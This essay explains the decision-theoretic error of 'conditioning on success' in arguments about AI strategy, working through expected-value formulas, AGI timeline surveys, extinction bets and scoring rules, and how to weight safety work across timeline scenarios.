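# Conditioning on Success: A Hidden Error in Arguments about AI Strategy

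## What it means to condition on success

Conditioning on success is the error of planning as if only the futures in which things turn out well could happen. It occurs in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where people argue over when powerful systems will arrive, how fast to build them and whether to share them. "Success" in these debates usually means that humanity survives advanced AI and keeps control of it. The failure that worries many participants most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, exists largely to prevent such a takeover.

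Suppose a developer can build an advanced AI system quickly or slowly. The fast plan has a 0.5 probability of success, and success is worth 100 units of value. The slow plan has a 0.8 probability of success, but success is worth only 80 because the benefits come later. Failure is worth 0 under either plan. If we compare the plans only in the cases where they succeed, the fast plan is better, 100 to 80. When we include the chance of failure, the fast plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the slow plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 80 = 64, so the slow plan is the better choice.

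### The full formula

The 0.5 and the 0.8 are conditional probabilities: the probability of success given that the developer picks a particular plan. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that B holds:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Supposing that B is true means discarding every case where B is false and rescaling the rest. Supposing success discards 50 of the hundred fast developers but only 20 of the slow ones, which biases the comparison toward the riskier plan.

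The 50 and the 64 are expected values, which average the values of an action's possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home leads to a dry, unencumbered walk worth 10 if it doesn't rain and a soaking worth 0 if it does, for an expected value of 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella. But a walker who considered only the walks that end dry would leave it at home, because a dry walk is worth twice as much without it.

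For an action $a$ that can end in success $S$ or failure $F$, the full calculation is:

$$V(a) = P(S \mid a)\,V(a, S) + P(F \mid a)\,V(a, F)$$

The value of an action is the probability of success given the action times the action's value if success occurs, plus the probability of failure given the action times its value if failure occurs. This is the two-outcome case of a general rule from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory of rational decision. As the philosopher Armendt states the rule, the value of an action is found by multiplying the probability of each consequence given the action by the value of the action and that consequence together, then adding the products.

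The second half of the formula, the failure branch, covers the probability and value of the futures without success. It dropped out of the example only because failure was worth 0. Ranking the two plans requires some view of what failure is worth. If failure were worth −50, the fast plan would come to 25 and the slow plan to 54, widening the gap between them from 14 to 29. If failure were worth more than about 47 under both plans, the fast plan would come out ahead, because its more frequent failures would matter less.

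Setting that value to 0 can be a deliberate simplification. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) splits the value of the future into a survival branch and a non-survival branch, and stipulates that the second is worth nothing. This leaves the probability of survival times the value of the future given survival, so the probability still affects the result. Forethought concedes that, from many perspectives, a future after an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly 0. It therefore defines "not surviving" more loosely, as anything that all but guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is roughly the best achievable future.

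Decision theorists disagree about what "given the action" means. Evidential decision theory uses the ratio above, so any good outcome that an action is evidence for counts in its favor. Under causal decision theory, only the good outcomes it causes count. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal view with airline passengers: people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. The dispute makes little difference to the two plans. If going slowly leaves more time to find faults in the system, it causes the higher chance of success, which counts in its favor under both theories.

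"Conditioning on success" describes the error but is not an established technical term for it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the similar phrase "success conditioning" means collecting many runs, picking out the ones that reached the goal, and training the system to imitate the actions taken in them (Russo, 2026, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*). Russo proved that the exact version of this procedure cannot make performance worse. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that on a broad class of problems, repeating it leads to the best policy that uses only actions the system was already willing to try.

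The procedure works because actions that fail more often appear less often among the successful runs. If a system tried the fast and slow plans equally often, the successes would split 50 to 80, and imitating them would raise the share of slow plans from 50% to about 62%. The developer who compares 100 with 80 leaves out how often each plan succeeds.

### Three forms of the error

In the value form, someone compares options by what they yield if they succeed and leaves out how each option changes the chance of success. Suppose a government is deciding whether to release an AI model as open-weight, which means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. The government compares this with keeping the model private and finds that publication would bring cheaper medicine and wider access to the technology. Those benefits arrive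 only if people stay in control of AI, but the government never asks how publication changes the chance that they do. Its comparison leaves out both $P(S \mid a)$ and what happens under each option if people lose control.

Adding a column for failure does not by itself repair the mistake, because the table must also account for how each action changes the probability of success. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who draws up a table before an exam, with one column for passing and one for failing. Passing is worth 5 to her if she hasn't studied and only 1 if she has, because she doesn't enjoy studying. Failing is worth −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. Not studying is better in both columns, so she concludes that she should not study. But she has treated her chance of passing as fixed, when it is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. With these probabilities,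 the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6.

Estimates by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggest how much the probability of success might change in the case of AI. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which presupposes the most political will, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The chance of avoiding a takeover is therefore 93% under Plan A and 25% under Plan E. If failure is worth 0, success under Plan E would have to be worth about 3.7 times as much as success under Plan A for the two plans to have equal expected value. These are one person's judgments, and no single developer can select Plan A, because the political will has to come from others. But a policy that pushes the world from one plan toward another changes the probability of success,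 which the value form omits.

In the belief form of the error, someone plans with the probabilities that would hold if success were known, instead of the probabilities they actually have. This is an easy mistake to make with AI timelines, which are forecasts, best given as probability distributions, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance to powerful AI arriving within three years, and thinks humanity would almost certainly lose control if it did. Because only the slower futures look survivable, the researcher drops every project that could help soon and plans as if the 50% were close to zero. The researcher could have a good reason to work on the slower futures if effort achieves more there, but that would not change the 50% probability.

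To see what goes wrong in the formula, let $w$ stand for a way the world might be, such as "powerful AI comes soon". The chance of success is an average over these possibilities:

$$P(S \mid a) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(S \mid a, w)$$

This assumes that the action does not affect which $w$ is true. The belief form uses the survival posterior $P(w \mid S)$ where it should use $P(w)$. That counts the chance of success twice, once in the weights and again in the term they multiply.

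Numbers from Forethought illustrate the size of the shift. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, or badly run, with a 38% risk. The overall probability of survival is 80%, and given survival, the chance that the world is well run rises from 50% to about 61%. A safety measure that halves the risk in either world would add one percentage point of survival in the well-run world and 19 in the badly run one, for an average gain of 10 points. A planner who used the probabilities conditional on survival would estimate the gain at about 8 points, undervaluing the measure by a fifth, because those probabilities give less weight to the badly run world, where the measure is most needed.

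Forethought uses the example to make a different point, with a different condition. It supposes that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody had not intervened to prevent it. Under that condition, the chance that the world is badly run rises to 95%. Forethought assumes that the future reaches 19% of its potential in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, so the expected share falls from 10% to 1.9%. This calculation is legitimate as a measure of a rescue's value in the futures where one takes place. The exact condition matters a great deal, because survival alone is evidence that the world is well run, while survival that required our intervention is strong evidence that it is badly run.

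The evidence form of the error is to infer safety from a record that contains only survivors. For example, a company's managers might conclude that its next model is safe to release because its earlier models, each more capable than the last, caused no catastrophe. But if one of those releases had led to a takeover that killed everyone, the managers would not be alive to draw any conclusion.

The evidence form of the error leaves out the cases that failed. A clean record supports the claim that a technology is safe only to the extent that a dangerous technology would probably have left a record of failures. If failure would leave no one to keep the record, anyone who reads a record will find a clean one, whether or not the releases were safe. Statisticians call the broader problem of missing failures survivorship bias. The absence of failures that would have left witnesses is still some evidence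 of safety. The evidence form makes the estimate of $P(S \mid a)$ too high before any plans are compared, so a planner can apply the full formula correctly and still choose badly.

### Why it goes unnoticed

People often assume success without saying so, by using words like "once". "Once we have aligned AI, it will speed up medical research" sounds like it describes only the order of events, but "once" implies that we will have aligned AI. The phrases "after the transition to advanced AI" and "when AI is doing our research for us" also imply that these events will happen. Replacing "once" with "if" leaves the outcome open, so the listener can at least ask how likely it is.

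People can overlook a condition even when it is stated explicitly. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018), Scott Garrabrant discusses how people are often asked for the date by which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, is 50% likely, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first". Garrabrant thinks most people answer as if collapse had never been possible.

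Detailed plans can also depend on such premises. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reconstructs the case for slowing AI development late, at a capability level the roadmap labels Min-H, where developers would hand over to AI systems they had checked for alignment and for skill at safety work. A later slowdown lets people get more useful safety work out of the AI. The distillation adds the assumption that existential risk before Min-H is relatively low, given the expected techniques for keeping AI under control. This may well be true, and the argument needs it, because people benefit from waiting only if they reach Min-H safely. But the roadmap does not state the assumption, so a reader who doubts it has no explicit claim to dispute.

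People can also leave out failure without deciding to. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 essay about facing bad odds on AI, observed that people rarely tell themselves they are assuming there is no other way to avoid disaster. They just don't ask the right question. The question is also unpleasant, because filling in the failure branch means putting a probability on human extinction and describing what a lost future would be like, whereas the success branch is full of things people want to talk about.

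### Optimism and wishful thinking

Plain optimism means overestimating the probability of success. An optimist who gave both plans a 95% chance of success would prefer the fast one, because its expected value would be 95 and the other's 76, but would change their mind on learning the true probabilities. Someone making the value form of the error may already know and accept those probabilities, 0.5 and 0.8, and still decide by comparing only the values of success, 100 and 80.

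Pessimists can make the same error. If the chances of success are cut to 0.05 and 0.08, the slow plan is still better overall, by 6.4 to 5, even though it is still worse given success, by 80 to 100. Poor odds may even make the error more tempting, as they do in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Coral, a security expert, tells Amber, who has a stake in a company building drones that trade goods, that the project is almost certain to be insecure. Amber does not dispute the odds. She proposes to "condition on everything you say being false", since she could succeed only if it was false. Coral replies that a person might get away with assuming one unlikely condition once in a lifetime, but that such conditions pile up. For example, five independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true will all be true only about once in 400 times.

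Amber wants the drones to work, and that desire affects what she is willing to suppose, so she is also guilty of wishful thinking. But someone can condition on success without wanting a particular result. An analyst with no stake in the outcome can make the same error by filling in a spreadsheet that has a column for benefits but none for the chance of receiving them.

Planning for an unlikely win can also be sound. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its title from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which draws could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come, while still knowing the odds. If every loss is equally bad, planning for the winning card does no harm in the games where it never arrives, and it gives the player the best chance of winning. The essay warns against using this reasoning to bet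 on one particular clever scheme for surviving AI. Several commenters went further, arguing that nobody can count the outs for AI as a card player often can. A desperate plan can use up money, trust or time that some other route to survival needed, and a planner who looks only at the futures where the plan works will overlook that loss.

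## AI forecasts that leave out catastrophe

When people ask for an AGI date "conditioned on" no earlier collapse, they are asking when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before any other catastrophe. Success here means that this assumption holds. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, Garrabrant uses an imaginary forecaster, Alice, to show that this condition makes AGI look closer than she thinks it is.

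If nuclear war were impossible, Alice would expect AGI within the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. If AGI were impossible, she would expect an extinction-level nuclear war within the same 100 years, also with every year equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

For AGI to arrive in year $x$, war must not have come already, and the chance of that is $1 - x/100$. Adding up the years to $t$ gives the probability that AGI actually arrives by then:

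$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = \int_0^t \frac{1}{100}\left(1-\frac{x}{100}\right)dx = \frac{t}{100}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{100}\right)^2$$

Over the full 100 years this comes to 1/2, since each event is equally likely to be first. Dividing by 1/2 gives the probability conditional on AGI coming first:

$$P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI first}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)^2$$

This reaches 50% at $t = 100(1 - 1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 29 years. Garrabrant gives the median as 33 years, which is actually the mean, but this doesn't affect the argument. The chance that war hasn't happened yet is 90% in year 10 and only 10% in year 90, so conditioning on no earlier war removes mostly late AGI dates.

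| How Alice treats nuclear war | Chance of AGI by year 50 | Year when AGI reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 50 |
| Supposes that AGI comes first | 75% | 29 |
| Leaves it in | 37.5% | 100 |

Someone who needs to know whether AGI will be here in year 50, perhaps to choose which research to start now, should use the 37.5% rather than the conditional answer, which is twice as high. Garrabrant would like Alice to say 50 years, because two people who disagree about AI progress can compare their views more easily if they don't also have to agree on the odds of nuclear war.

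### Taking the war out

Garrabrant proposes a different procedure to get that answer. Alice draws a random future. If it ends in nuclear war in year 40, she draws another, but only from futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe happens before year 40. She repeats this until she draws a future that ends with AGI. Ordinary conditioning also discards the future that ends in war and draws again, but it draws from all futures, so the replacement may have AGI in year 10.

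The procedure recovers 50 because it cancels the war and lets the future continue from that point. If neither AGI nor war has happened by year 40, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the remaining 60 years, just as it would be if war were impossible. A commenter suggested reweighting futures instead of redrawing them. For Alice, this works if a future with AGI in year $x$ gets the weight $1/(1-x/100)$, which exactly offsets the loss of late AGI dates to war.

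Another commenter objected that the procedure's meaning becomes unclear when AGI and war share causes. Suppose Alice thinks both would come sooner in a tense world than in a calm one, and she draws a future with a war in year 20. The replacement must come from worlds where neither had happened by year 20, and those are mostly calm. She has swapped a tense world for a calm one, so she can't learn from the new date when AGI would have arrived if somebody had prevented that war.

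The commenter thought it simpler to ask what Alice would predict about AGI with the other considerations removed, but that question has a similar difficulty. A third commenter pointed out that military conflict drove early computing and could both speed up AGI and raise the risk of nuclear war. If Alice removes nuclear war from her forecast, she still has to decide whether to remove the rivalry that would lead to it.

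Leaving out catastrophes can also make a forecast suddenly shorter when a possible setback gets worse. A commenter imagined forecasting the first human landing on another planet, expected in 50 years if all goes well, with some chance of a setback such as a pandemic or an economic disaster. If that chance is one half, a setback that would delay the landing by 20 years makes the average forecast 60 years, and one that would delay it by 80 years makes the average 90. But if the setback were slightly worse and counted as a catastrophe, the forecaster would have to exclude it, and the forecast would drop back to 50 years.

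### What surveys ask AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers includes a similar condition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers of 1,714 people gave a 50% chance of this milestone by 2047.

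This condition is broader than Garrabrant's. A war or depression that set research back by decades would presumably count as a major disruption even if civilization survived, so the condition removes many delays along with the catastrophes. It is also ambiguous, because a respondent might treat disruption as impossible, as Garrabrant would prefer, or might consider only futures in which no disruption comes before the milestone, which favors early dates. In either case, 2047 is not the year by which respondents thought the milestone was 50% likely once the chance of disruption is included.

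Grace and her colleagues kept the condition in their abstract, where the forecast begins "If science continues undisrupted". Others who repeat the figure often leave out the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a 50% probability by 2047 without mentioning disruption. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also omits the condition when it describes how researchers' forecasts moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047.

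The 2023 survey also allows a rough comparison. It asked another 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, but did not tell them to assume undisrupted science. Their combined answer was 2116. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. They thought respondents' expectations of major disruption could conceivably explain it. Alice's example shows that such a large effect is possible, since including the possibility of war moves her 50% date from year 50 to year 100.

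The condition probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. Disruption has little time to happen in the first few years, yet the two groups' forecasts already differed there. People gave a 10% chance by 2027 when asked about tasks, and by 2037 when asked about occupations. The questions also differed in other ways. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that people asked about occupations first had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

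One commenter on Garrabrant's post doubted that better wording would change survey answers much, since most people probably ignore other catastrophes already. But the same survey shows that wording can matter a lot. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities. Respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A separate group gave 10% to this happening because humans could not control AI, even though that is only one way it could happen and so can't be more likely.

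These results suggest that respondents do not work out exactly what a question implies, which supports the commenter's view that few of them apply the condition literally. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the disruption instruction. Grace and her colleagues could measure that effect by giving the instruction to a random half of respondents, as they already do with other wordings. According to Grace's *FAQ* (2025), the team has kept its questions almost identical across surveys so that it can track changes in opinion, and dropping the instruction for everyone would make that harder.

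A better design is to ask separately how likely the event is and when it would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between April 20 and May 11, 2026, with a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065.

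Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The remaining 20% covers very different futures, including those in which AGI proves too hard to build and those in which, after a catastrophe possibly caused by AGI itself, no panel exists to reach agreement.

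These dates may be too late for an unrelated reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected it to be slower.

Newer forecasts also state conditions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also argue for a slowdown, which is consistent with their forecast because it describes what to expect without one. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends stating such conditions because a warning that people heed will otherwise look like a failed prediction. Unlike the absence of a nuclear war in Alice's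 forecast, a slowdown is something readers might choose.

### Bets nobody can collect

Money and scores are meant to make forecasters careful, but they work badly for forecasts of human extinction, where success means that humanity survives. Someone who correctly bets on extinction can't collect. Forecasters can receive rewards paid after the outcome only if humanity survives, so these rewards give them a reason to forecast as if survival were certain.

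In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world. Yudkowsky, the pessimist, could not collect after the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 immediately, as he explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

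Caplan's acceptance of these terms reveals little about how likely he thinks the end of the world is, even though they look like even odds. He describes the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Suppose he could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation. By 2030 his $100 would grow to about $129, whereas the bet would pay him $200 if the world survives. If the world ends, he can spend neither sum. He should therefore take the bet whether he thinks the risk is 1% or 40%.

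The same is true of a pessimist who can borrow. Yudkowsky would have owed about $129 on an ordinary loan at 2%, which is better than owing $200 if he survives and no worse if he doesn't. The risk matters more to a pessimist with no access to cheap credit. If such a person values a dollar now and a dollar in 2030 equally, Caplan's terms are attractive only if the chance of the world ending is above 50%. Even then, the pessimist gains nothing from receiving the money early if they set it aside for repayment instead of spending it.

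Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with the same 2030 deadline. He paid $250 and will receive an inflation-adjusted $500 if he wins. That would double his money in under four years, so the other side is effectively borrowing at roughly 19% a year or more after inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took this view seriously would do so. This argument has some force against anyone nearly certain of imminent extinction, but much less against someone who puts the risk at 20% and so expects an 80% chance of having to repay.

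In a larger bet, the early payment funded campaigning. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which €10,000 went to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, in return for €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. A pessimist may value campaigning now far more than having money later. But if the campaign works, it also changes the probability of the outcome the two sides bet on.

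Prediction markets normally pay out only after the event, so they lack this partial remedy. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless in every future, while the opposite contract pays in every future where anyone can use the money. Traders seeking profit should therefore push the price of the extinction contract toward zero, even if they are all worried about extinction. The forecasting site Manifold uses a play currency called mana, which gives people more freedom to trade on their opinions. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *ai doom markets* described many of the extinction markets there as "mana-weighted polls", because people who bet on extinction cannot benefit from being right.

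Kendiukhov also created markets that could resolve while people are still alive, such as whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Traders can collect their winnings on that question, but its price measures what they expect Yudkowsky to say.

Forecasting tournaments have the same problem with points. They commonly use a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines as one that gives forecasters their highest expected score only when they report their true probability. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of $1-(y-x)^2$, where $y$ is the reported probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

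Now let $p$ be the forecaster's true probability, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be how much the forecaster values points received if the event happens and if it doesn't. The best report is:

$$y = \frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1+(1-p)\,w_0}$$

If the two weights are equal, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For extinction, $w_1$ is 0, so the best report is 0 whatever the forecaster believes. If humanity survives, someone who honestly reported a 20% risk will score 0.96, while someone who reported 0 will score 1. Any later ranking can only happen if humanity survives, so the second forecaster will rank higher.

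Delay alone can distort forecasts, even when every forecaster lives to be rewarded. If the question is whether something will happen by 2100, a forecaster may be rewarded early if it does but must wait until 2100 if it doesn't. Someone who values the late reward half as much as the early one does best by reporting 33% when their true probability is 20%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence from a forecasting tournament that people responded to this incentive by misreporting their expectations. It considers four possible remedies and concludes that rewarding honesty is inherently difficult when an event could happen at any future time.

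## Choosing AI safety work by the futures in which humanity survives

People who want to prevent an AI takeover have to choose work that will help in time. A researcher could test the safety of this year's models, or train students who will be influential in 2040. Training students achieves little if AGI arrives in 2029. Some people make this choice by asking how much time humanity has in the futures where it succeeds, meaning that it survives advanced AI and keeps control of it.

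Some people argue that humanity is more likely to survive if AGI comes late, because people will have had longer to learn how to align it. They infer that if humanity survives, AGI probably came later than we would otherwise expect. They add that safety work is useful only if humanity survives, and conclude that people should choose work suited to those later dates.

The premise about time is plausible, and the shift toward later dates follows from it by ordinary probability. Safety work is useful only if humanity survives, but the argument misuses this fact. The purpose of the work is to save futures that would otherwise end in takeover, so a planner who considers only the futures that would go well anyway leaves out the ones the work could save.

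The forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines* applies a version of this argument. It puts a 70% chance on AGI within 20 years and assumes that unaligned AGI would mean extinction. For decisions about alignment strategy, however, it uses a date roughly 30 years away, a cursory estimate of AGI's median arrival date if alignment eventually succeeds.

The author thinks people will have had to create most of that extra time. In more than 80% of the futures with aligned AGI, the author expects people to have delayed it by over five years, either by agreeing to hold off building it or by partly aligning a limited AI system and using it to negotiate a delay. The author still considers the work urgent because most of the 30 years will not be available unless people act to delay AGI.

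That is a good reason to work on delaying AGI, but a poor reason to start a project that needs 25 years. Such a project is useful only if other people achieve the delay, and the 30-year figure is conditional on their success.

One commenter on the post suggested focusing on the marginal surviving futures, in which humanity barely solves alignment or barely reaches a necessary treaty, instead of the median one. This is an improvement because effort is most likely to change the outcome in those futures, as a vote is in a close election. But the planner still has to ask how likely each of those close calls is.

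Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists this argument, which it calls "playing to your outs", among nine considerations for choosing between short and long timelines. The argument is that people who think AI will very probably kill everyone might expect timelines to be long if humanity survives, and might do more good by investing in those futures. Delaney adds that in theory we should weight the impact of our actions in each timeline by how likely that timeline is. Doing this would avoid the error of conditioning on success.

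### How the error can reverse a decision

In an example with made-up numbers, a planner gives short timelines a probability of 0.6 and long timelines 0.4. Humanity's chance of survival is 0.2 if timelines are short and 0.7 if they are long. The probability that timelines are short and humanity survives is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability that they are long and humanity survives is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The total probability of survival is therefore 0.40. Given survival, the chance that timelines are short is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%, and the chance that they are long is 70%.

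The planner can fund one of two projects. The first raises the chance of survival by 0.02, but only if timelines are short, and the second raises it by 0.01, but only if timelines are long.

| Weights the planner uses | Value of the short-timelines project | Value of the long-timelines project |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probabilities, 60:40 | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 |
| Survival posterior, 30:70 | 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 |

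The project for short timelines is three times as valuable, but a planner who uses the survival posterior will choose the other one. The survival posterior halves the weight on short timelines because humanity usually fails there. But the extra 0.02 consists of futures that would have been among those failures, ending in takeover, without the project.

Planning for short timelines isn't always the better choice. If the second project added 0.04 instead of 0.01, it would be worth 0.016 and the planner should fund it. The choice depends on leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome within one scenario, before weighting by that scenario's probability. Kokotajlo (2020) asked for reasons to favor short or long timelines apart from their probabilities in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He suggested that AI safety may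 be more neglected if timelines are short, so that each person's work counts for more.

### When the survival posterior gives the right weights

Planners often can't estimate leverage directly, but they may have some idea of how it varies from one scenario to another. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of a scenario, $p_w$ the chance of survival in it, and $\Delta_w$ the amount by which a project raises that chance. The project's total gain is:

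$$\text{gain} = \sum_w P(w)\,\Delta_w$$

If the project multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor in every scenario, $\Delta_w$ is proportional to $p_w$. Each scenario then contributes in proportion to $P(w)\,p_w$, which is the survival posterior before rescaling, so the survival posterior gives exactly the right weights for this kind of project.

Suppose that, whenever AGI arrives, there is a separate 10% chance that an engineered pandemic later kills everyone, and that the survival probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 already include this danger. A vaccine program that removed it would raise the chance of survival from 0.2 to about 0.22 if timelines are short and from 0.7 to about 0.78 if they are long. Weighted by the probability of each timeline, 70% of the program's benefit comes from long timelines. The people running it should design it mainly for long timelines, because it helps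 only if humanity survives AI, which is more likely when timelines are long.

Most alignment work is different, because it aims to get past the main obstacle rather than remove a separate danger. One model of such work is the logistic success curve, from Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber hopes that security advice could raise a drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times as likely improves them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%.

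The same improvement would matter far more to a project with a 15% chance, because multiplying its odds by five would raise that chance to about 47%. Plotted against the logarithm of the odds, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. A small increase in the log odds raises the probability by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, so each scenario's weight is $P(w)\,p_w(1-p_w)$. For the planner above, this is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096 for short timelines and 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.084 for long ones, or about 53:47.

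On this model, the argument for playing to your outs is sound only if the planner thinks survival is unlikely in every scenario, including those where AGI takes a long time. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the weight is close to $P(w)\,p_w$. If the planner's chances of survival were 0.02 and 0.07 instead of 0.2 and 0.7, the correct weights would be about 31:69, almost the same as the survival posterior. The argument doesn't work for someone who thinks humanity will probably be fine if AGI takes 30 years.

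Delaney also describes the opposite approach, "firefighting", for people who think catastrophe is unlikely. They may see most of the danger in unusually short timelines, so that the median catastrophe happens at, say, the 20th percentile of their forecast. Delaney suggests that those who care most about preventing extinction should focus on those early dates.

This is conditioning on failure, and it can mislead in the same way. The planner's chance of failure is 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long, which gives weights of 0.48 to 0.12, or 80:20. Those weights are right if the work removes the same fraction of the risk in every scenario, and nearly right on the logistic curve if survival is very likely in all of them. But they give almost full weight to a scenario in which takeover is 99.9% certain, even if no one could do anything to reduce the risk there.

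The planner's weights under each assumption are:

| What the work does in every scenario | Weight on each scenario | Short : long |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same number of percentage points | $P(w)$ | 60:40 |
| Multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor | $P(w)\,p_w$ | 30:70 |
| Multiplies the odds of survival by the same small factor | $P(w)\,p_w(1-p_w)$ | 53:47 |
| Removes the same fraction of the risk | $P(w)(1-p_w)$ | 80:20 |

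The same forecast can therefore favor short timelines by four to one or long timelines by more than two to one, depending on how the work helps. People who agree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be can still disagree about what to do.

### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky returned to this subject in 2022, when he thought humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI. He urged people to measure their work by how much it improved the log odds of survival, since the percentage might never visibly change. He called this "dying with dignity". Someone with a clever scheme for saving the world might want to act as if it will work, because everyone will die anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky told such people not to condition on a "comfortable improbability".

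One of his reasons, which Coral also gives Amber, was that such assumptions pile up. Suppose a plan would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but only if three independent assumptions all hold, each with a 30% chance of being true. All three will hold only 2.7% of the time, so the plan adds about half a percentage point on average. A dull project that adds one point whatever happens is nearly twice as good. But someone who has already granted the assumptions will think the plan is 20 times better than the dull project.

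Yudkowsky also thought that the inventors of these schemes misjudge how humanity would survive. If experts are wrong about AI in a way that makes it easier to control, it probably won't be the particular way somebody bet on. The people best placed to benefit from a surprise will be those who kept an accurate picture of their situation and had resources left when it came. He added that such schemes often do active harm, because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

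The arithmetic applies to any plan. The other two points are judgments about how people behave and how the problem might be solved. They are persuasive against dramatic schemes, but less so against choosing a slow research project over a fast one.

They are persuasive about dramatic schemes, but they have less force against someone who simply chooses a slow research project over a fast one.

Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He agreed that people should maximize the log odds of survival, but he found talk of dying demotivating. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing "all your plans will fail" so often had hurt their motivation too. He also distinguished improbable things that are comfortable to assume from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right,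 and he thought people could legitimately work on one of them even if the others are unlikely.

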